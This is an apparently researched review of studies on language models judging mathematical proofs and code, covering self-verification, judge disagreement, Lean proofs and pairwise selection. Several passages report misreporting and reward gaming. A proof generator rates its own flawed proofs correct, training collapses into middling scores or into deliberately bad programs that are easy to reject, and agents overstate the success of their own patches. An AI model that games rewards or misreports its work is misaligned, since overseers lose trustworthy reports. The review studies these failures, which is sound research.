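In Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, ten reasoning models each wrote proofs for 200 problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and sorted their errors into ten types. Four types dominated for every model and at every level of difficulty:

- **Logical violations**, such as concluding from $a < b$ and $c < d$ that $a - c < b - d$.
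- **Hidden assumptions**, such as differentiating a function known only to be continuous.
- **Vague arguments**, which call a step obvious instead of justifying it.
- **Incomplete proofs**, such as showing that $A$ implies $B$ when the task is to show that they are equivalent.

Only the first type necessarily contains a false step. In an incomplete proof, every sentence may be true, so the verifier has to identify what is missing. This is harder than finding a contradiction, and the judgment also depends on how much detail a proof needs. Gemini tended to be too strict. When a proof correctly used an advanced theorem, Gemini sometimes labeled it incomplete because it didn't start from first principles. Incomplete proofs may therefore be less common than the classification suggests.

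Guo and colleagues also had the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 judge the proofs. The three judges disagreed widely. The table shows the share of proofs that each accepted.

| Solver | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Doubao 1.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 14.0% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| o3 | 32.5% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37.0% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
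| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 59.0% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all ten solvers | 29.1% | 42.3% | 50.6% |

Gemini's and Doubao's acceptance rates for o3's proofs differ by 31 points, so the two judges must have disagreed on at least 62 of the 200 proofs. The judges mostly agreed on which solvers were better, so a ranking of solvers can look reliable even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

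Human annotators checked 240 proofs, and their verdicts mostly matched Gemini's. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and it was 0.87 for Gemini's own proofs. When they disagreed, it was usually because Gemini was stricter. The close match between Gemini and the annotators suggests that the other two judges accepted many flawed proofs.

Gemini's verdicts give a rough minimum for how often DeepSeek-R1 accepts its own flawed proofs. If those verdicts were all correct, 63% of DeepSeek-R1's proofs were flawed. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 19.5 percentage points more of its proofs than Gemini did, so it would have accepted at least 31% of the flawed ones. The true minimum is somewhat lower because Gemini rejected some valid proofs.

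DeepSeek-R1 may also have been slightly lenient toward itself. Its acceptance rate was 19.5 percentage points higher than Gemini's for R1's own proofs, compared with an average of 12.5 points higher for the other nine solvers' proofs. But the gap was also large for o1's proofs, at 17 points, and R1 could also have accepted more of its own proofs because it repeated its mistakes when judging them. Gemini judged its own proofs more strictly than any other judge did, as it did with other solvers' proofs.

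Telling models to check their work while writing didn't help much. Guo and colleagues tried three prompts that asked for a check of every step, a fully rigorous argument, or both. With Gemini grading the proofs, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 37.0% without these prompts and between 32.5% and 37.5% with them. For o4-mini, it was 21.0% without them and between 20.5% and 24.5% with them. The largest improvement was 4.5 percentage points, or nine proofs, for Doubao 1.5.

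### Proof grading by 2026 models

Newer models are better graders, but they still don't match experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used the same six USAMO problems and planted errors in correct solutions, choosing each error to cost a certain number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

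$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one grader gives $i$ points and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen if their grades were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, one disagreement of four points counts as much as sixteen of one point.

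The two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76. They were identical for only 58% of the solutions but within one point for 85%. Every model had a kappa below 0.70 when it graded in the ordinary way with a reference solution and the marking scheme. With neither, the best model reached 0.53.

Many of the models still scored proofs too high. With the reference material and a single attempt at grading, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave an average of 1.35 points too many per solution, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 and Kimi K2.5 2.24, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. In the 2025 experiment, the averages were 0.8 points too many for o4-mini, 2.2 for Claude 3.7 and 2.4 for o3-mini. The two sets of averages are only loosely comparable, because most of the 2025 proofs deserved almost no points, which left more room to score them too high.

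A model's strictness can also depend heavily on whether it sees the reference material. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.5 points too many with the material and 3.4 too few without it. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, agreed better with the experts when they didn't have it. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

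The result without reference material is the relevant one for self-verification, since a model that already had a correct proof would not need to write its own. But a kappa of 0.53 probably understates how well models find errors, because a grader who doesn't know the marking scheme could spot every gap and still deduct the wrong number of points. The planted errors could instead inflate the kappa, because a model may find them more easily than its own errors.

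Deciding whether a proof passes is easier than grading it. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses 1,000 olympiad proofs with expert grades and finds that a judge doesn't need to be a strong model to make this decision if it has a reference solution. This fits the modest differences Naik and colleagues found between large and small judges. Verdicts may still be unreliable without a reference, and even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*.

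Research mathematics adds a further difficulty because few people can check the verdicts. *LemmaBench* (2026) takes lemmas from recent papers, has models prove them and uses a model as judge. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and found 67% to 83% of them correct (the judge's precision), depending on which model had written the proof. They reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model, so a single proof changes these figures by 5 to 10 percentage points.

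The *LemmaBench* judge also rejected some proofs for imprecisions that mathematicians would ignore, much as Gemini did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. So a verifier's error rates depend partly on the standard of proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tests seven judges, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on university-level proofs using two rubrics. One rubric allows a proof to skip steps that a specialist would find trivial, so a rejection that is correct under the other rubric can be a false alarm under this one.

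### A proof generator and a separate verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared a model's judgment of its own proofs with that of a specially trained verifier. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers rewarded the verifier for matching these scores and used a second model to check that the flaws it listed were real. They then trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as the reward.

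When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They don't report how often this happened. The generator could use the verifier's criticism to repair a proof, but it didn't find those flaws itself.

The verifier differed from the generator in two ways. It had been trained to give verdicts, and it judged each proof in a new prompt, while the generator judged its proof immediately after writing it. Khullar and colleagues found that judging code immediately after writing it is enough to make models more lenient toward it. Lack of knowledge seems a less likely cause, because in the training runs that Shao and colleagues describe, the generator started from the verifier's weights. If the generator they observed did too, it had once been able to find such flaws.

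In response, they made the self-assessment part of the reward. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$ and the generator claims a score of $s'$, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

where $m$, between 0 and 1, measures whether the flaws listed in the self-assessment are real and justify the score. The table shows the reward for each combination when $m = 1$.

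| Verifier's score | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Before the change, the generator's claim had no effect on its reward. Now an accurate claim earns the highest reward in every row, even when the proof is flawed. A correct proof still earns far more than a flawed one that is honestly assessed, which encourages the generator to repair the flaws it finds before it answers. The rule rewards claiming the more likely verdict, not expressing degrees of doubt. If the generator estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless, its best choice is still to claim 1.

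After this training, the generator's self-assessments became useful. Shao and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each problem from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The attempts that the generator rated highest scored well above the average attempt, and scores rose further when it could revise its proofs up to seven times. But the scores came from the verifier whose judgments the generator had learned to predict. If the verifier consistently misses some kind of error, the generator learns to rate proofs with that error as correct, and this test can't detect the problem.

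Human grading provides a more independent test. For the hardest problems, the final generator wrote the proofs and judged them itself. It kept a pool of candidates, judged each one 64 times, and revised the best until one passed every check or it had completed 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs and found that the model had fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model had typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

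This is the best evidence so far that a model can judge its own proofs well, although it comes from only a few dozen problems. It also shows that doing so may take many checks. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 checks all miss it about once in 850 cases. If the chance is 1%, they miss it about half the time, and if the model never notices that kind of flaw, more checks don't help. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject correct proofs. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a correct proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time.

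### What a formal proof settles

Formal proof checkers avoid unreliable verdicts. In Lean, the most widely used checker in this field, an author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the permitted rules. If the proof passes and adds no unproved assumptions, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it, or how well the author judges proofs. Someone must still check that the formal statement matches what the author meant.

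The USAMO problem at the start of this section shows how that can go wrong. When Lean divides one natural number by another, it rounds down, so 4 divided by 3 is 1. Suppose a model uses this kind of division to translate the problem as asking when $S_k(n)$ divided by $n+1$ is an integer. The result is then an integer for every $k$, odd or even, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of this. The proof is valid, but the statement it proves is not the olympiad problem. A faithful translation would say that $n+1$ divides the sum. A model that has misunderstood a problem may build the same misunderstanding into the formal statement, and a proof checker will not detect it.

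Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the results filled 249 pages, and each came with a Lean proof. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the arguments but still has to read each statement and every definition it depends on. The formal proof doesn't have to follow the written one, so it can establish that a theorem is true even if the written proof has a gap.

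Many results have no formal proof yet. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger collection of results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, which came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some results without them could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof.

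The warning soon proved justified. Techno-Science reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Lean would not have accepted a step with the wrong sign. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is not an error rate because it counts only the problems readers found in one day. The mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

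The correctness of the unformalised results is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI described the same problem eight months earlier in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), after an internal model attempted ten research problems. A model's verdict would be most valuable for such proofs, but its accuracy is also hardest to test on them. Lean can help researchers measure how often a verifier rejects true results, since a formal proof confirms that a result is true. But a failed attempt to formalise a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong, because the necessary definitions may be missing from Lean's library or the translation may be difficult. To measure how often a verifier accepts invalid proofs, researchers still need experts to find the errors.

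## Judging code

A verifier can check a program by running it, which it can't do with a written proof. A single wrong output shows that the program is incorrect. Passing a test is weaker evidence, because each test covers only one input and whoever writes it has to know the right output. Benchmarks count a program as correct if it passes every test in a set hidden from the solver. A model that checks its program without those tests has to write its own, so the expected outputs depend on its interpretation of the task.

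Suppose the task is to return the second-highest distinct score in a list. A model overlooks the word "distinct" and writes a program that sorts the scores from high to low and returns the second entry. The model then writes two tests.

| Scores | Program's output | Output the model expects | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 80, 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 90, 90, 70 | 90 | 90 | 70 |

The program passes both tests but would fail a hidden test with tied scores. The model's second test uses the right kind of input, but its expected output comes from the same misreading as the program. If the model had understood the task but accidentally sorted the scores in the wrong direction, the program would have returned 70 for the first list, and the test would have caught the error. Self-written tests are therefore better at finding slips than misunderstandings. Lean similarly can't detect that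 a formal statement mistranslates the problem.

A model can judge code by reading it, by writing and running tests, or by choosing between two programs. Nobody seems to have tried all three methods on the same programs, so we can only partly compare the methods.

### Tests by the program's author

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often self-written tests catch faults. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write ten programs for each task in three Python benchmarks. They kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs on at most half of the benchmark's tests, and for each task chose the one that failed the fewest. They counted a fault as detected only if one of the model's tests failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

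The model's tests detected about 14% of faults when the faulty program was already in the conversation as the model's own reply, and about 25% when the model wrote the tests in a new conversation from the task description alone. All five models did significantly better in the new conversation, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

A new conversation isn't enough by itself, though. When the researchers gave models the faulty program along with the task description in a new conversation, detection was 13.2 points lower on average than with the description alone. Giving them only the program made little further difference (1.9 points). Models that could see the program apparently relied on it to decide what the outputs should be. Hiding who wrote the code wouldn't prevent this, since the code itself is misleading.

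Writing more tests didn't solve the problem either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the program and also had to check and revise its tests, it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 when it saw only the description, but its fault detection rate was 7.6 points lower. The tests also covered most of the code, usually running more than 95% of the lines. Tests written from the description alone often revealed fewer differences in output between the faulty and correct programs, yet they detected more faults. This is probably because their expected outputs were more accurate, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check those outputs directly.

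Reasoning didn't remove the effect. GPT-5-mini, which reasoned, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not, both lost nearly 14 points when they wrote tests after the faulty program. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to write more tests that confirm a bug when they see buggy code, and more useful tests when they see the corrected version. These models may be better at working out what a program does, which helps only if the program is correct.

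Tests written from the description missed 75% of the faults, and tests written after the program missed 86%, partly because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to find. Suppose a program is equally likely to be correct or faulty, and the tests never reject a correct program. Passing tests written from the description would then raise the chance that the program is correct from 50% to 57%, and passing tests written after the program would raise it to 54%. In practice, tests with wrong expected outputs also reject some correct programs, but the experiment included only faulty programs, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

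When a model writes tests for a faulty program, seeing the program may affect the tests more than having written it. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that, on two of three benchmarks, Llama 3's own incorrect code lowered the accuracy of its tests less than incorrect code from other sources did. The result comes from only one older model, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if models favoured their own code.

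### Judging by reading alone

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models that judge programs without running them. It contains 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-competition problems, and each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. The answers are programs, repairs of faulty programs, or tests. The researchers showed each pair to 26 models in both orders and averaged the results. Random guessing would score 50%. The researchers prompted general-purpose models to solve each problem themselves before comparing the answers.

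Reasoning models did much better than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 82.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 79.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason at length, scored 59.1%. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6%, more than a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained as a judge (56.4%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning, because the reasoning models are generally also newer and better at programming. But the results fit the view that being able to solve problems helps with judging solutions, especially as the prompt encouraged the judges to use that ability.

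Judging tests was harder than judging programs for most models. Qwen3-8B chose the correct program 71.2% of the time but the correct test only 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. To judge a test, a model that can't run code must work out the right output for a particular input by reasoning alone. This difficulty may be another reason self-written tests are unreliable.

The order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) also finds that order matters. General models' overall accuracy differed by 8 to 24 points from their accuracy on a measure that accounts for order. However, the paper tests agreement with developers' preferences, not correctness.

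Verdicts also varied with the model that wrote the code. The table shows how often judges chose the correct program when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both programs and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both.

| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 90.5% | 17.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.0% | 87.4% | 18.4 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3% | 73.4% | 12.1 points |
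| QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 88.2% | 26.8 points |
| Average of 12 judges | 62.1% | 79.5% | 17.4 points |

Gemini judged its own programs much less accurately than Claude's, but the average judge showed almost exactly the same gap. Favouritism can't explain the gap, because both programs in each pair came from the same model. Gemini's mistakes were evidently harder for everyone to detect, or occurred on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, where judges more often accepted wrong solutions from stronger solvers.

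A stricter test by Jiang and colleagues suggests that Gemini may also have had particular trouble with its own mistakes. The judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one in a set of five candidates. On Claude 3.7's programs, Gemini scored 81.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.5%. On Gemini's own programs, Gemini scored 42.5% and Sonnet 4 scored 44.3%. Each judge therefore did relatively worse on programs from its own family, which would be expected if related models repeat each other's mistakes. With only two judges, this could be a coincidence.

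### Choosing among a model's own programs

A judge can also score each program separately and pick the one with the highest score, but this often produces ties. When Jiang and colleagues asked ten reasoning models to rate programs from 1 to 5, the correct and incorrect programs in a pair got the same score about half the time. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs, lower in only 7.3%, and the same in the rest. If it guessed when scores were tied, it would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it compared the programs directly. By the same calculation, direct comparison is more accurate for all ten models, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

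*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparison also helps models choose among their own programs. A model writes, for example, 16 programs for one task, then looks at them two at a time and scores each from 1 to 10. Comparing every pair would take 120 calls to the model, so the method uses only 16 to 48. It first compares each program a minimum number of times, then mostly pairs programs with similar results so far, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament.

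A clear win counts for more than a narrow one. If programs $i$ and $j$ receive scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, their comparison has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a small minimum so that ties still count a little. A program's final rating is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, a program that beats one rival 9 to 3 and loses to another 6 to 7 has a win with weight 6/9 and a loss with weight 1/9. Its rating is therefore 6/7, or about 0.86, whereas an ordinary win rate would be 0.5.

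The table shows the share of tasks solved after the model chose one of its own programs. CodeContests contains programming-competition problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real software bugs.

| Model and benchmark | Highest separate score | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CodeContests | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Lite | 28.3% | 33.3% |

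On SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug and judged them from only the bug description and the proposed changes. Always submitting the first patch would have fixed 26.3% of the bugs. Scoring the patches separately fixed only about six more of the 300 bugs, while comparing them fixed 21 more. The small gain from separate scores fits Lu and colleagues' finding that strong models add little by judging their own solutions. However, the larger gain from comparisons shows that the model could still tell many of its better patches from worse ones.

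Comparison used more computing power in some of these tests, but this doesn't explain its whole advantage. When each method had 64 model calls for writing and judging combined, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 45% of coding tasks with comparisons and 33% with separate scores. Pairing solutions by tournament rather than at random helped only a little. GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, another set of competition problems, with the tournament and 72.5% with random pairs.

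The researchers' examples suggest why separate scores do worse. In one task, only 4 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 16 programs were correct, but 12 received a perfect 10, including at least eight wrong ones. The selected program worked on the task's examples but was too slow for large inputs. In a direct comparison, the model noticed that another program used a faster method. Comparing two programs can thus draw the model's attention to a difference that it might not have looked for when scoring each one alone.

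The comparisons helped most on hard problems, where GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%. However, if all 16 programs misread "distinct" as in the earlier example, the model will still choose one of them, so a user needs a separate verdict or an outside test to decide whether to trust the chosen program.

### Training a model to write and compare programs

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on comparisons makes a model better at choosing. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct only to write programs and another both to write and to compare them. For each training problem, the first copy wrote eight programs, while the second wrote four programs and made four comparisons.

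The jointly trained copy solved more problems on its first attempt even though it had practised writing half as many programs. It led by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. As in the mathematics experiments, practice at judging seems to improve solving.

The evidence that joint training improves judging beyond this is less clear. When both copies used pairwise comparison to choose among their programs, the jointly trained copy led by 3.6 points on one version of LiveCodeBench, hardly more than its lead on first attempts. Most of that lead could come from writing better programs instead of choosing better among them. Having both copies judge the same set of programs would have separated the two effects.

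The form of judging practice did matter. A third copy, trained to write programs and score them one at a time, solved 47.4% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench after choosing among its programs, while the copy trained on comparisons solved 53.9%. Comparisons also worked better with the model's current programs than with programs it had written before training, which matches what Liu and colleagues found in mathematics.

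Joint training can go wrong in two ways that show how self-judgment fails. In one, the model gives every program a middling score. Suppose the score $v$ ranges from 0 to 1, the correct label $y$ is 0 or 1, and the reward is $1 - |v-y|$. If the model thinks a program is equally likely to be right or wrong, its expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-v) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever score it gives. A score of 0.5 guarantees this reward, so the model can avoid large errors without learning to distinguish good programs from bad ones. Singh and colleagues therefore gave no reward for scores more than 0.2 away from the correct label.

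In the other kind of collapse, the model writes empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to reject. It then earns a high reward for judging while its programs get worse. So when a model judges its own work more accurately, the reason may be that its mistakes have become easier to spot. The researchers prevented this collapse by training only on comparisons that included at least one correct program.

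### Verdicts on a model's own patches

Newer models have had great difficulty judging their own work on larger software tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files and 107 lines on average. In a separate session, each model then received the task and its own finished patch and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read the project's files but couldn't run code, so it couldn't see test results.

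The researchers also asked the model for an estimate before it had seen any patch, and tried a version of the review in which they told it to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimates and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for both kinds of review. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that were correct | 35% | 22% | 27% |
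| Estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC, before seeing a patch | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. A developer who knows the usual success rate can adjust the estimates to correct for this, but that won't help much if good and bad patches receive similar scores. Showing the models the patch didn't make their scores better at separating good patches from bad ones and may have made them worse, perhaps because a plausible patch distracts from what makes the task difficult. With only 100 tasks per model, though, none of the differences between methods is statistically significant.

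Looking for bugs lowered all the estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for correct and failing patches, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for failing patches, though this difference, too, may be due to chance.

These results are very different from those of Khullar and colleagues, who found an AUC of 0.99 when GPT-5 judged its own patches in a new conversation. Those patches came from short exchanges, whereas the SWE-bench Pro patches came from agents that could explore the project and run commands. The agents had probably fixed many of the obvious mistakes before the review, leaving subtler ones for the reviewer. The SWE-bench Pro tasks were also larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from earlier checking.

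### Own code and other models' code

Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge each other's patches, with 25 patches in each comparison. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average estimate of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches did pass the tests more often on the full set of tasks. The researchers describe GPT's higher estimate for its own patches as self-preference, but its 23-point gap is only four points wider than Gemini's, which is far too small a difference to establish favouritism with so few patches.

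The models were also no worse at recognising failures in their own patches than in each other's. Gemini's AUC was 0.57 for its own patches and 0.55 for GPT's, while GPT's was 0.55 for its own and 0.39 for Gemini's. With 25 patches, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) found one clear case of self-preference and traced much of it to style. They showed models pairs of short Python programs without saying which model wrote each one, and asked which was better. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of 254 pairs. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's program in 64.2% and 63.4% of the same pairs, so Claude favoured its own work by about 11 percentage points compared with the other two judges.

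Claude Haiku mostly seems to favor documented code. When only one of the two programs had a docstring, a short description inside the code, it chose that program 84% of the time, and 76% of the time when neither program was its own. It showed no preference for its own programs over those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also documents its code. GPT-5 showed no preference for its own programs over DeepSeek-V3's.

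Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, docstrings and type annotations and renamed local variables, without changing what the programs did. Claude now chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 47.8% of the time, and the combined self-preference of the two models fell from 11.0 to 4.3 points, which is not statistically significant. A preference for certain styles could also explain part of the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues measured on similar Python tasks.

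This kind of self-preference also did little harm in the experiment. In 228 of the 254 pairs, both programs passed the tests or both failed, so Claude's choice couldn't have made the result less correct. The other 26 pairs are too few to estimate how often Claude preferred its own wrong program to a correct one.

Although Barkhordar and Thapa ran these tests in 2026, the judges were models from 2025. There seems to be no published comparison of how flagship models released since the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues judge their own code and other models' code. Such a comparison would need to put all the programs in a common style, so that a preference for docstrings isn't mistaken for favouritism.
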